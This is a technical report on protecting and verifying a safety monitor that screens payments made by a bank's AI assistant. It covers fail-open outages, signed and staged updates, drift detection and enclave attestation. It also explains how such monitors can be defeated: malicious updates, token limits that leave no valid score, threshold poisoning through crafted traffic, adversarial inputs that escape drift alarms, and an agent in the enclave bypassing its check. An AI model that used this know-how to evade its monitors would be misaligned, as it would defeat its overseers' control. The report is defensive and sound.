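Another bank might set these rules differently. If card freezes can proceed during an outage, for instance, an attacker who has taken over the assistant could lock customers out of their cards. The bank could reverse this, which it often cannot do with a completed transfer.

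When the monitor returns, the payment service should submit each waiting payment to it with up-to-date account history, and send the payment only if the monitor allows it. If every request had to wait, an hour's outage would leave about 42,000 in the queue. With the six processors the bank needs for its busiest times, the monitor could check 120 requests a second and clear the backlog in under seven minutes, even with new requests arriving. With one processor, clearing it would take more than 80 minutes, and many waiting payments might time out again.

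### Noticing that the monitor has stopped

A monitor that fails open can be down for weeks without any customer complaining, so staff need another way to find out. One common method is polling, where another machine regularly checks whether the monitor is working. Websense's *Providing system information* describes an older web filter that uses polling. When the filtering service stops responding, the gateway permits or blocks traffic, depending on a setting, and then polls the service to detect when it returns. The bank's payment service could poll the monitor over their existing connection. If the staff's own tools polled it instead, the monitor would have to accept connections from another machine.

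The monitor sends a heartbeat, a short message at fixed intervals, over the one-way link that already carries its logs. The log store raises an alarm when the messages stop, so nothing has to connect to the monitor.

Suppose the monitor sends the log store a heartbeat every 10 seconds and the link loses 1 message in 1,000. Raising an alarm after one missing message would produce about nine false alarms a day. If the log store waited for three missing in a row, and losses were independent, a false alarm would occur about once in 300 years, and staff would still learn of a real failure within about 40 seconds. Real losses often come in bursts, so false alarms would be more frequent than that.

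A simple heartbeat shows only that some part of the monitor is still running, and the part that sends heartbeats may carry on after the classifier has stopped. The bank can include in each heartbeat the number of payments checked so far and the classifier's scores on two built-in test payments, one harmless and one harmful. If the payment service also reports how many payments it submitted, the log store can compare the two counts. The monitor should number its heartbeats, as it does its log records, and sign them digitally, so that an attacker on the network cannot replay old ones after stopping the monitor. An attacker who controls the monitor can still forge heartbeats.

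A missing heartbeat should alert a person and leave the payment service's rules unchanged. The link may have broken while the monitor is still working, and if the service failed open automatically, anyone who could cut the link could get payments through unchecked. Managers may still want to allow unchecked payments during a long outage. A manual switch for this is a management interface, and an attacker might cause an outage just to get somebody to use it. Any such switch should require approval from two people, apply only to payments that would otherwise wait, and expire after an hour.

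## Updating the monitor without opening a way in

Staff will have to change the monitor many times after installing it, because thieves invent new scams, honest customers change their habits and engineers find faults. A monitor that nobody can change gets worse at its job, often without anyone noticing. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) points out that a classifier whose accuracy falls from 95% to 80% gives no error message, and that its owner may take days or weeks to find out.

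Any route that lets staff improve the monitor could also let an attacker weaken it. An attacker who can install an update does not need to probe the monitor or disguise a harmful payment, because the update can make the monitor allow the payment. The bank therefore has to control who can install updates and limit the damage a bad update can do.

### Settings need the same protection as code

| What staff change | Why they change it | How a small change could defeat the monitor |
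|---|---|---|
| Code | To fix faults and add checks | The monitor returns "allow" for every payment |
| Weights | To recognise new kinds of fraud | Payments to one thief get low scores |
| Thresholds | To balance false blocks against misses | No score is high enough to cause a block |
| Rules | To set caps and exceptions | One payee becomes exempt |
| Block lists | To stop payments to known thieves | One account disappears from the list |
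| Limits on time and length | To control costs and delays | The monitor stops before it reaches a verdict |

One wrong number in a monitor's settings can disable it as thoroughly as a rewritten program. It would therefore be a mistake for a company to review every change to the code but let staff edit the thresholds and rules on a settings page without review.

Leong found that monitors built on three reasoning models, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave no valid score for any of 100 prompts when their output was limited to 16 tokens, because their hidden reasoning used up the limit. If the surrounding software turns an empty answer into a default score, the monitor still seems to be working.

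A quick test with harmless prompts might not reveal that a token limit is too low. With o3, half of the harmless prompts got a valid score at 46 tokens, but harmful prompts with an added attack string needed 117 tokens for the same rate. The harmful prompts also differed in length from the harmless ones, so the cause of the gap is unclear. Even so, a limit of 80 tokens would work for most of the harmless prompts and leave more than half of the attacks without a valid score.

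The bank should therefore put the code, weights, thresholds, rules and limits in a single package and apply the same controls to all of it. This also keeps matching parts together, which matters because a threshold that suits one set of weights may be far too high for the next.

### The key switch on a safety controller

An industrial safety controller reads a plant's sensors and shuts the plant down if conditions become dangerous. In June and August 2017, attackers used malware called Triton against the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in the Middle East. The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) describes how the attackers moved from the company's office network through its control network to the safety system. The US government attributes the attack to a Russian state research institute.

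The Schneider Electric controllers have a physical key switch, which engineers turn to "program" to change the software. The switch could have blocked the malware, which needed it to be in that position and also needed access to the safety network, according to an advisory in the GCVE vulnerability database. But according to Trend Micro's *TRITON Wielding Its Trident*, the switch was in the program position during the attack, and somebody had connected the controller to the plant's operations network, contrary to standard practice.

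The plant avoided disaster partly by luck. Bugs in the malware caused several controllers to detect a fault, so the plant shut down automatically, and the investigation found the intruders. Without those bugs, the attackers could have prevented the safety system from acting in an emergency.

Security Affairs' *Triton malware zero day SIS* reported that Schneider Electric advised customers to leave the switch in the program position only while configuring the controller. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security added that staff should remove the key and store it securely, and that operators' screens should show an alarm whenever the controller is in program mode. The FBI also recommends auditing the keys regularly and never connecting engineering computers to any other network.

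The bank can apply the same idea by keeping the monitor's files locked except during an update. Two members of staff open an update window, an alarm shows while the window is open, and the window closes automatically after an hour. A physical key has no such timer, which is one reason people leave it in the wrong position.

The bank should also restrict access to its plans for updates and emergencies. After the August attack, the intruders broke into a file server again to find out how the plant had responded.

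### Signing and installing a release

An attacker might still get in during an update window, so the monitor's machine also has to check what it installs. The Update Framework, a public specification for doing this safely, divides authority among several digital keys so that an attacker who steals one cannot install whatever they like. Its designers began work in 2009, building on research that had found security flaws in all the popular tools for installing Linux software.

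| Role | What its keys sign | Where the owner keeps them |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The list of trusted keys for every role, and how many signatures each role needs | Offline |
| Targets | The hash and size of each file to install | Offline |
| Snapshot | The current version numbers of the lists that the targets keys sign | Offline |
| Timestamp | A short-lived statement of which snapshot is the latest | Online |

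The timestamp key has to be online because a program uses it to sign a new statement at regular intervals. The Update Framework's *Roles and metadata* explains that this is why the snapshot role has separate keys, which can stay offline. A thief with only the timestamp key could delay updates but could not get a new file accepted.

**Build and approval.** An engineer builds the package on a machine that the bank uses for nothing else. Two other people then check it independently. They can check the code by rebuilding it and comparing hashes. Retraining rarely produces identical weights, so they check the weights by running the bank's tests themselves and checking where the training data came from.

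**Signing.** Each approver signs with their own key, on a computer that never connects to a network. Suppose three people hold targets keys and a release needs two signatures. If each key had an independent 1% chance of being stolen in a year, the chance of a thief getting at least two would be about 1 in 3,400. The third key lets the bank keep releasing updates if it loses one.

**Fetching.** A small program called the updater runs on the monitor's machine under its own account. It regularly fetches the latest timestamp from a release server and downloads the package during an update window. Because the updater makes the connection, the monitor's machine does not need to accept incoming connections, which an attacker could use. The release server needs little protection because it holds none of the offline keys. An attacker who controlled it could withhold an update. They could also send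 an endless file, but the updater stops reading once it reaches the signed size.

The updater counts the valid signatures, compares the hashes, and gives the monitor the files only if both checks pass. It also rejects any release with a version number lower than the current one. Otherwise, an attacker could reinstall an old version that the bank had signed but later found to be weak.

Signed statements also expire. If the timestamp is valid for one day, an attacker can block updates for at most a day before the updater detects it. The Update Framework leaves the response to the operator. The bank should keep the current version running and alert staff, because if the monitor shut itself down, anyone who could cut the connection could stop payments.

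**Replacing keys.** If someone steals a root key, the other holders sign a new list of root keys without it. The updater accepts the new list only if it has enough signatures from the old keys and enough from the new ones. This fails if attackers have stolen enough root keys to sign a list themselves. In that case, the specification advises operators to assume that the attackers have taken over the affected machines, and the bank would have to rebuild the monitor from scratch.

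The ban on old version numbers stops the bank from simply reinstalling the previous release when a new one turns out to be faulty. The bank can sign the old files again under a higher number, but people have to fetch their offline keys first. It is quicker to keep the previous version running alongside the new one until staff are sure of the new one.

After each installation, the updater sends the version number and hash to the log store, where staff can compare them with what the approvers signed. If the monitor runs in an enclave, attestation can also prove to outsiders which version is running.

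### What a signature cannot catch

A signature shows who approved an update, but the people who approved it may have missed a fault. On 19 July 2024, an update from the security company CrowdStrike made more than 8 million Windows machines crash and restart repeatedly, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*. CrowdStrike had released the update itself, so stricter signing would not have prevented the outage.

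The update contained only new detection rules, which CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) classes as configuration data, not code. But the program that read them ran partly in the kernel, the core of Windows, where a fault can crash the whole machine.

Each rule compares details of an event with a pattern. For one new type of rule, the definition listed 21 inputs, but the program supplied only 20. This did no harm for months because every rule of that type had a wildcard, which matches anything, in the 21st place. One of the new rules on 19 July used the 21st input, so the program tried to read a value beyond the end of its list, and Windows crashed.

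CrowdStrike's validator checked the new rules, but it also assumed that there would be 21 inputs. The automated tests for that rule type had 12 cases, all with a wildcard in the 21st place. Staff had released four such rules in March and April without trouble. The company's *Falcon Content Update Preliminary Post Incident Report* cites those releases, the earlier testing and trust in the validator as grounds for the July release. None of this evidence covered a rule with a specific value in the 21st place, which the July release introduced.

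| What went wrong | What CrowdStrike changed |
|---|---|
| The definition and the program disagreed about the number of inputs | A build tool now compares the two numbers |
| The program read beyond the end of its list | The program checks the length first |
| The tests used wildcards | Every input gets a test without a wildcard |
| The validator expected 21 inputs | New checks reject rules that use more inputs than the program supplies |
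| Staff did not test each new rule in the program that would read it | They test every new rule before release |
| Rules did not go out in stages | Each rule goes to a small test group, then to larger groups, with a wait between them |

CrowdStrike also gave customers more control over when and where they receive new rules, and hired two outside companies to review its code. Most of the changes in the table prevent this fault or similar ones. Staged release is more broadly useful because it limits the damage from faults nobody has thought of.

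Microsoft now requires companies that make security software for Windows to release updates gradually and watch for problems, according to *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025). The document also describes work to let security products run outside the kernel, where a fault should do less damage. Microsoft advises customers to check that their suppliers offer staged updates, so that customers can control the pace.

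A slow release delays protection, though. CrowdStrike sends rules as data so it can respond to new attacks without changing the program. If a new scam caused 20 harmful requests a day and the monitor missed them all, 40 would get through during a two-day release.

The bank can reduce this delay by treating additions to the block list separately, because they can cause false blocks but cannot make the monitor allow anything new. The Update Framework lets the targets role give another key authority over certain files only, so the fraud team could have a key that works for the block list but not for weights or thresholds. The monitor should let that key only add accounts, up to perhaps 100 a day, so that someone who stole it could not block all the bank's customers.

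### The bank's staged release

Suppose the bank has a new version of the monitor that should catch more invoice fraud, and the current version wrongly blocks 0.5% of harmless requests. Staff start with a day of shadow running, in which the payment service sends every payment to both versions but acts only on the current one's decisions. Reviewers then look at the payments on which the versions disagree, starting with any that the current version blocked and the new one would have allowed. This review will show whether the new version has stopped recognising an old scam, but it won't reveal harmful payments that both versions miss.

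The new version then starts to block payments for a small share of customers. The bank handles about 41,667 requests an hour, nearly all of them harmless, so the expected number of false blocks in an hour is:

| Share of traffic | Requests in one hour | If the false-block rate is still 0.5% | If it has risen to 1.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 417 | 2 | 6 |
| 10% | 4,167 | 21 | 63 |
| All | 41,667 | 208 | 625 |

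At 1% of traffic, an hour is too short to detect the increase reliably. If blocks are independent and staff stop the release at six or more blocks, they will stop about 1 in 50 good releases but let about 4 in 10 bad ones continue. At 10% of traffic, they can stop the release at 40 or more blocks and make either mistake at most about once in 1,000 releases.

The hour at 1% is still worthwhile because it catches severe faults. A version that blocked everything would stop about seven payments a minute, and staff would see the problem almost immediately. If the bank started with all its customers, the same version would stop about 700 a minute.

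The bank could also get the evidence by staying at 1% for ten hours. Both options cover the same number of requests, so if the false-block rate had risen to 1.5%, honest customers would face about 42 extra false blocks either way. The longer wait at 1% limits the damage if the fault is much worse than that, and it covers more times of day.

Staff can count blocks without reviewing each one first. Only about four harmful requests an hour reach the whole bank, so the 10% group should receive about 0.4 an hour, and nearly every block there will be false. Because harmful requests are so rare, a staged release shows almost nothing about how many the monitor misses. Staff have to measure that beforehand with a prepared set of harmful examples.

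In CRN's *Microsoft OS Security CVP Weston Is Working With Competitors*, Microsoft's David Weston warns that early groups give false assurance unless they have the right mix of locations and hardware. The bank's early groups should include businesses as well as individuals. Even then, a version that works on ordinary days may fail on payday, when companies send hundreds of similar payments at once. The bank should keep the previous version ready until the new one has been through at least one payday.

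While two versions are running, the bank should use a secret rule to assign each account to one of them. If the payment service instead chose a version at random for each request, a thief whose payment failed could try again and perhaps get the weaker version. For accounts in the early groups, the bank can also have both versions check each payment and send the money only if both allow it. The new version then cannot let through a payment that the old one would have stopped, although false blocks will rise slightly.

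The setting that splits traffic between monitor versions is another management interface. One person should be able to return all traffic to the previous version quickly, but to no other version. Moving traffic to a newer version should require two people.

### Learning from live traffic

A monitor that learned automatically from live traffic would save the bank much of this work. It would also give outsiders a way to change its weights or thresholds without a key or anyone's approval, because an attacker can write some of that traffic.

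Suppose the monitor adjusts its threshold every day to flag the 5,000 highest-scoring payments. An attacker sends 2,500 obviously suspicious payments from stolen accounts. These fill half of the places and raise the threshold, so about half of the payments the monitor would normally have flagged now pass. The attacker's real theft may be among them.

A safer use of live traffic is to warn staff that something has changed. Leong tested this on four safety classifiers, including Llama Guard 3 and Google's ShieldGemma. The method compares recent scores with a reference set of scores from harmless prompts, and needs nobody to label the new items. For each possible score x, let F(x) be the share of items that score x or less. The method then calculates the largest gap between the two sets:

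D = max over x of |F(x) for recent items − F(x) for reference items|.

An alarm sounds when D passes a limit set from harmless traffic. Each test had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 of a different kind, such as paraphrased harmful requests or known jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards). In 694 of 800 runs (86.8%), the alarm sounded after the change and stayed silent on a matching stream of harmless prompts. With a window of the 100 most recent items, the alarm sounded an average of about 40 items after the change. In the other 106 runs, the alarm sounded too early or also sounded on the harmless stream, but it never missed the change completely.

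These results don't carry over easily to a bank. The new prompts were mostly harmful and arrived all at once, so the tests measured an abrupt change in scores rather than a loss of accuracy. In a simulation where only some of the items changed, at least 20% had to change for the method to detect it four times out of five. A slower method that adds up small differences needed 4%. Harmful requests are 0.01% of the bank's traffic, and a hundredfold increase would bring them only to 1%. The bank has far more data than the simulation did, which might reveal smaller changes, but nobody tested that.

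The alarm also responds to harmless changes in traffic. When Leong mixed ordinary prompts with code, creative writing and long conversations, the false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Resetting the alarm's limit using similar mixed traffic lowered the rate to 2.6%, so the bank would need to set its own limit using payments from ordinary days, paydays and holidays.

A successful attack may not set off the alarm. In a small test with 22 texts designed to fool one of the classifiers, the method detected no change in that classifier's scores in 38 of 40 runs. The classifier had given the texts low scores, so most of them looked like ordinary harmless traffic.

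Leong also tried to adapt the classifiers automatically after an alarm. The method labels each item "harmful", "harmless" or both, and aims to include the true label 90% of the time. To adapt, it gives more weight to older labelled examples that resemble the new traffic. This did nothing useful for three of the four classifiers, because the program that compared old and new items could tell them apart perfectly and so gave every old example the same minimum weight. No error message appeared, so an operator would have assumed that the classifier had adapted.

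Reducing each item's internal representation to 32 numbers increased how often the true label was included on known jailbreaks, from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard and from 69% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma. Leong did not repeat this test on other kinds of change. The fourth classifier, which adapted without the reduction, gained 39 percentage points on paraphrased prompts but only 2 on text designed to fool it. Adaptation was therefore weakest against deliberate attack, which the bank worries about most.

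The bank can still learn from live traffic if people control the process. Staff take a sample from the log store, decide which payments were harmful, and train a new version of the monitor on another machine. They limit how many examples can come from one account or payee, because customers' reports can be false and a thief may have planted some of the payments. The new version then goes through the same approval, signing and staged release as any other.

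### When the watched model changes

The monitor can also become less effective without being changed. In *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) studied this with a simulated self-driving car. A neural network drove the car, and a separate monitor used laser measurements of nearby objects to brake before a crash. They saved the network at five stages of its training and ran each version through 2,400 scenarios. They then replayed every crash with the monitor switched on to see how many it could prevent.

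In ordinary traffic, the network's crash rate without the monitor fell from 0.95 per kilometre in the first version to 0.29 in the fifth. But the share of crashes the monitor prevented also fell, from 76% to 57%. The fifth version had learned to avoid many of the easy hazards, so a larger share of the remaining ones were kinds the monitor handled badly.

With twice as many vehicles on the road, the car as a whole became less safe between the second version and the fifth:

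| | Second version | Fifth version |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes per kilometre without the monitor | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| Share of those crashes that the monitor prevented | 75% | 60% |
| Crashes per kilometre with the monitor | 0.17 | 0.20 |

The overall crash rate is the network's own crash rate multiplied by the share of those crashes that the monitor fails to prevent. Here, the network's own rate fell by 26%, but the share the monitor failed to prevent rose from 25% to 40%, so the overall rate rose by 18%. An engineer who reused the monitor's old success rate would have underestimated the fifth version's crash rate by 39%, averaged over all the traffic conditions.

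Terrosi and colleagues stress that their car was unrealistically dangerous and that the numbers don't apply to real vehicles. Their experiment also ruled out crashes caused by the monitor braking at the wrong moment. It shows that a better model can make the whole system less safe, but not how often this happens.

The monitor's catch rate can fall without any increase in thefts. Suppose the bank's assistant gets a new model that refuses 60 of the day's 100 harmful requests, all of which the monitor would have caught. The monitor still misses the same five, so its catch rate falls from 95% to 87.5% while the number of thefts stays the same. But if the new model also splits large payments into several small ones, and this gets three more harmful requests past the monitor, eight succeed instead of five. The bank therefore has to count the harmful requests that get past both the model and the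 monitor, which it can do only by testing the two together.

If the bank rents its model, it should ask the supplier for a fixed version, so that the model cannot change before the bank runs this test. If the monitor includes an activation probe, staff must retrain the probe before the test. After the test, the bank should release the new model in stages, as it would a new monitor.

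## Proving to outsiders which monitor ran

Suppose a customer loses €5,000 to a thief, and the bank replies that its monitor checked the payment and allowed it. The customer cannot confirm this, because the designers have blocked outside access to the monitor. Outsiders have only the bank's word that the monitor exists, that it ran on this payment, and that it was the version the bank had described to its regulator.

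The bank might be careless or dishonest. Skipping the check would save computing time and avoid false blocks, and honest customers would notice nothing. A regulator could send an inspector, but the bank could install a different version of the monitor the next day. Enclaves let outsiders check for themselves which monitor ran, without giving them access to it.

### How an enclave proves what it ran

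An enclave is a protected area of a machine whose memory the rest of the machine cannot read or change. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a guide by the security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic, explains that even the core of the operating system has no access, and that the hardware turns off debugging tools that could monitor or alter the program. Whoever runs the machine can still shut the enclave down or hold back its messages, so the bank needs rules for what to do when a verdict is missing.

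The hardware also holds a secret signing key, which it uses for attestation, a signed statement of which code the enclave is running. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, applied this to safety monitors. In their notation, a public program f takes an input x and a secret s, and produces a result r = f(x, s). The proof takes five steps:

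1. **Measure.** When the enclave loads f, the hardware computes a hash of the code, m.
2. **Run.** The program processes x and produces r.
3. **Commit.** The program computes d = Hash(x, r), which ties the result to that input.
4. **Sign.** The hardware puts m and d in an attestation document and signs it.
5. **Check.** An outsider checks the signature using a public key from the chip maker or cloud provider. They then build f from its published source code and compare its hash with m. Finally, they hash their own copies of x and r and compare the answer with d.

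The check on d depends on the check on m. The program supplies d itself, so a program written to deceive could supply the hash of something else. Once outsiders have confirmed m, they can read the source code and see that the program hashes the real input and result.

For the bank, x would include the proposed payment, the customer's signed request, the invoice and the account history, and r would be the verdict. Each payment also needs a unique number, or the bank could reuse an old proof for an identical payment. The result r should leave out the monitor's score, because the score would help anyone probing the monitor.

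Each proof covers only one payment, so the bank could produce proofs for the payments it checked and omit the rest. To detect this, the regulator could get a list of the assistant's payments from the payment network and ask the bank for a valid proof of an "allow" verdict for each one.

### Testing the idea on a working agent

Jin and colleagues consider a smaller operator, a developer who offers an agent online and advertises that it uses a well-known public monitor. The developer might skip the monitor or run a weakened version, but may also have an honest reason to keep the agent's design private.

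Their solution is a public wrapper program that contains the monitor. The enclave first loads and measures the wrapper, then the developer adds the private agent as the secret s. All the agent's inputs, outputs and tool calls pass through the wrapper. Users can therefore verify the monitor's code without seeing the agent.

The researchers built this with OpenClaw, an open-source agent, using OpenAI's GPT-5.1. They ran it in AWS Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's version of the technology. The enclave held a small Linux system and a local server. The agent could reach a language model only through this server, which applied the monitor. They tried Llama Guard 3 and Loki, which checks factual claims by searching the web, as monitors.

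The researchers then simulated tampering. Users' checks detected all 10 changes to the monitor's code, all 100 changes to the attestation document and all 100 changes to the agent's response. This is good evidence that the researchers implemented the checks correctly, but they did not test whether the enclave would withstand an attack or whether an agent inside it could bypass the monitor.

The enclave slowed every step:

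| Step | Inside the enclave | Without an enclave | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety check by Llama Guard 3 | 547 ms | 421 ms | 30% |
| Agent's response in the safety test | 2,828 ms | 2,050 ms | 38% |
| Fact check by Loki | 20,408 ms | 15,964 ms | 28% |
| Agent's response in the factual test | 2,408 ms | 1,930 ms | 25% |

Response times varied widely between requests, so these percentages are rough. Producing each attestation took another 98 milliseconds, and checking one took 5.

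A delay of 98 milliseconds would hardly bother a chatbot user, but it limits an enclave that produces one attestation at a time to about 10 a second. The bank averages 12 payments a second and needs to handle 120. It could use a method from *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026). The enclave creates a new signing key when it starts, and the hardware attests to that key once. The enclave then signs each result with the key, which normally takes less than a millisecond.

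The enclave needs a larger machine because it has to keep the whole Linux system and its software in memory. That machine cost $0.192 an hour, compared with $0.0104 for an ordinary machine that could run the agent. Over a year, the totals are about $1,700 and $90, a difference that might matter to a hobbyist but not to a bank.

An answer can be harmful even if it comes with a valid proof that the monitor ran. In these tests, Llama Guard 3 missed 46% of unsafe content. A developer can also search for harmful answers that the public monitor allows, then have the agent give them with valid proofs. Jin and colleagues therefore warn against advertising proof that a monitor ran as proof of safety.

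In their implementation, Llama Guard 3 ran on an outside service, and the wrapper sent it text to check. The attestation covers the code that contacted the service but not the weights the service used, so it proves less than a user might assume. If the bank rented its monitor's model in the same way, it would need a separate attestation from the supplier.

The researchers also built a demonstration on the messaging app Telegram, where d covers only the response. In the example, a user asks whether to put $20,000 of savings into a new cryptocurrency, and the agent advises against it. Somebody could show that answer under a different question, and the proof would still be valid. The full method prevents this by including the question in the hash.

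### Keeping the monitor secret while proving that it ran

Members of the public can check m only if they can build the program themselves, so its code has to be public. If the bank published the whole monitor, thieves could study a copy offline.

The bank can reduce this conflict by letting different people check different things about the monitor. Outsiders can compare hashes to check whether the bank is still using the version it declared. Finding out what that version does requires reading the code, and finding out how well it works requires testing it.

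#### Publishing a hash and showing the code to an auditor

Bicakci designed a system for public agencies that use a language model to help score grant applications. Applicants who knew the scoring rules could tailor their applications to score well, but they also have a right to know that the agency applied the rules it announced. The agency therefore signs a list of hashes of the model, the scoring rules, the prompt and the software that runs them, and posts it to a public log when it adopts the policy. Anyone can compare an attestation with the list, but the hashed items stay private.

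This prevents the agency from changing the rules after seeing the applications. It does not show applicants that the rules are fair, because they cannot work out the rules from a hash. They have to trust an auditor who has read the rules. Bicakci also sees a conflict of interest if the agency keeps the list itself, and would prefer an independent body to hold it.

The design records one hash of the original document and another of the cleaned text that the model reads. The bank could do the same with invoices. An auditor could then rerun the text extraction and confirm that the monitor had read the customer's real invoice. Bicakci describes the design but doesn't report a working version, so its speed and cost are unknown.

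#### Publishing the code but not the weights

The bank could publish the program and keep the weights and thresholds private. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend a general-purpose loader, a program that can run many models and contains no secrets of its own. The weights stay encrypted outside the enclave. A separate key service releases the decryption key only when the enclave presents an attestation with an approved m.

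Because the loader can run many models, its hash does not show which one it ran. A bank could load a model that approved every payment, and the hash would stay the same. The loader therefore has to hash the weights, thresholds and rules, and include the result in the signed document.

A hash can fail to protect a short secret. If a threshold has three decimal places, it has only about 1,000 possible values, and anyone can hash them all to see which one matches. The bank should hash the threshold together with the secret weights, or append a long random number to it before hashing.

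The key service also creates a new management interface, and anyone who can edit the service's rules can obtain the weights. Staff have to remove old enclave versions from the service's approved list. Otherwise, an attacker could start one with a known flaw, obtain the key, and use the flaw to steal the weights.

#### Running the audit inside an enclave

If the weights stay private, outsiders also need evidence that the model works. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) proposed a way to test a model without the developer or the auditor revealing their secrets. The developer sends encrypted weights to an enclave, and the auditor sends encrypted test code and data. The enclave runs the tests and publishes one overall result, with an attestation that contains hashes of the model and the tests. When the model later answers a user, a second attestation links the answer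 to the model that passed the audit.

The bank's regulator could use this method to test the monitor on a secret set of harmful and harmless payments. The bank could not train the monitor on those examples, and the regulator would never hold the weights. The hash would also have to cover the threshold, or the bank could pass the test with a strict threshold and relax it afterwards. The regulator should replace the examples occasionally, because each published result reveals a little about them.

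The researchers, at the University of Cambridge, tested a compressed version of Llama-3.1-8B with 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks:

| | Enclave | Similar processor, no enclave | GPU, uncompressed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Accuracy on general-knowledge questions | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |

At the paper's prices, the enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. The paper gives the ratio as 21.7, but that figure matches the ordinary processor in the middle column. Most of the gap comes from using an ordinary processor, since the enclave itself roughly doubled the cost. Schnabl and colleagues expect a GPU with enclave support could cut the overhead to about 5 times.

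The lower accuracy comes mainly from compressing the model and giving it less room for text, not from the enclave. One suggestion is that a developer could audit a compressed copy and deploy the full model, with an attestation that the copy was made from the full model. The attestation would not prove that the two behave alike, so the bank's regulator should insist on testing the exact version that checks payments.

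#### Keeping a public log of versions

A bank could still show the regulator a strict version of the monitor and use a weaker one for some customers. A public log makes this harder. Before using a version, the bank adds its hash to the log, which anyone can read, and outsiders reject any attestation whose hash isn't on it. The log also combines all its entries into a single hash, so anyone who saved an earlier combined hash can detect a deleted or altered entry. People need to compare the combined hashes they see, because a dishonest log operator could show different lists to different people.

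Apple uses such a log for Private Cloud Compute, the servers that handle AI requests too demanding for its phones and computers. Apple promises that a device will send data only to a server that attests that it is running publicly listed software (Willison, 2024). Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes tools that let researchers check the log, download each release and run it on a Mac. Apple therefore publishes the programs as well as their hashes, but the bank could publish only the hashes and keep the weights private.

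The bank's app could make the same check before it submits a payment. But the bank also writes the app, so a regulator would need its own program to verify the proofs.

Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* also rules out special access for staff, even during an outage. The bank could apply the same rule to the monitor and put the emergency switch in the payment service instead. Staff could still send payments without a check, but those payments would lack proof that the monitor had checked them, and the regulator would see how many there were.

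#### Combining the methods

| Method | What outsiders can check | What they must trust | What an attacker learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish everything | Which monitor ran and how it works | The enclave | The whole monitor |
| Publish a hash and show an auditor the code | Whether the declared version ran | The auditor's judgment of the code | When the version changes |
| Publish the code but not the weights | How the program handles an item, and whether the weights have changed | That the weights work well | The program without its weights |
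| Audit inside an enclave | Whether the version that ran passed the tests | That the secret tests are good | The published result |
| Keep a public log | Whether the version is on the public list | That people compare copies of the log | Hashes, or whole programs if the log includes them |

The bank's best option is probably to publish the loader, keep the weights and thresholds private, log every version, and let the regulator run its tests in an enclave. The public would see the code that calls the classifier, applies the threshold and signs the verdict, which is also the part engineers have the best chance of verifying. Thieves would learn which fields the monitor reads, but not its weights.

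This would slow updates, because each new version needs a log entry and an audit as well as a staged release. During a new scam, the regulator could allow urgent releases before the audit, provided they are logged as unaudited and then audited within a week. Additions to the block list, which the bank already handles separately, could have their own log entries and skip the audit.

### Extending the enclave to a GPU

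The bank's small classifier can run on an ordinary processor, but a monitor built on a large language model usually needs a GPU or another AI accelerator. An enclave that covers only the main processor would leave the model's weights and data exposed on the accelerator. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two ways to extend the enclave's protection to the accelerator.

The stronger option is an accelerator with its own enclave. It receives encrypted data, decrypts it in private memory, and encrypts the results before sending them back. In one arrangement, the main processor passes the data along, but only the accelerator can decrypt it. In the other, an enclave on the main processor decrypts the data and re-encrypts it for the accelerator, so both enclaves have to be secure.

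If the accelerator has no enclave, designers can connect it to the main processor's enclave. They can use hardware controls that let only the enclave communicate with the accelerator, or they can treat a whole virtual machine, including the accelerator, as the enclave. The second method adds an entire operating system to the trusted computing base. In both cases, data travels to the accelerator unencrypted, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic acknowledge that the protection is imperfect.

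An outsider then needs evidence about both the main processor and the GPU. Intel offers a service that checks the processor's attestation and forwards the GPU's evidence to an NVIDIA service. Large models may also need several GPUs. NVIDIA's release notes now list a protected mode for eight Hopper GPUs together, although Schnabl and colleagues wrote in 2025 that enclaves could not span more than one GPU.

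Companies are starting to use GPU enclaves at scale. For example, *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes Apple moving some of its AI requests to NVIDIA GPUs in Google's data centres in 2026. To avoid relying on the enclaves alone, Apple keeps a permanent record of every machine in the system. For parts that could leak users' data, it also requires attestations that rest on at least two independent vendors. It planned to introduce the full set of protections gradually over the summer.

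To prove that an activation probe ran, the supplier would have to put the watched model in a GPU enclave along with the probe, because the two run together. This would be much more work than protecting a separate payment classifier.

### What the proof still depends on

*AI Identity* (2026) points out that an enclave will run bad code as faithfully as good code. If a bug in the monitor lets some payments skip the classifier, every attestation will still correctly identify the faulty version. Jin and colleagues warn that an agent that shares the enclave with the monitor and can run commands there might bypass the check. They suggest letting developers add only prompt text, which the enclave can't execute as a program. The bank avoids this problem because its assistant runs outside the enclave.

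The published source code may also differ from the program in the enclave. An attacker who controls the build machine can add something that isn't in the source. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend a reproducible build, in which anyone who follows the same steps gets an identical file. Every step has to be reproducible, including packaging the program for the enclave. If that isn't possible, specialists can compare the finished file with the source, but outsiders then have to trust their analysis.

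Some researchers want to attest to what a system did as well as which code it ran. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) proposes attesting that an AI agent's observed actions on a shared supercomputer stayed within limits derived from its authorised job. The bank could similarly attest that no payment exceeded the customer's daily cap. Such a statement would mean more to a customer than a version number, but it works only for limits that somebody can state precisely.

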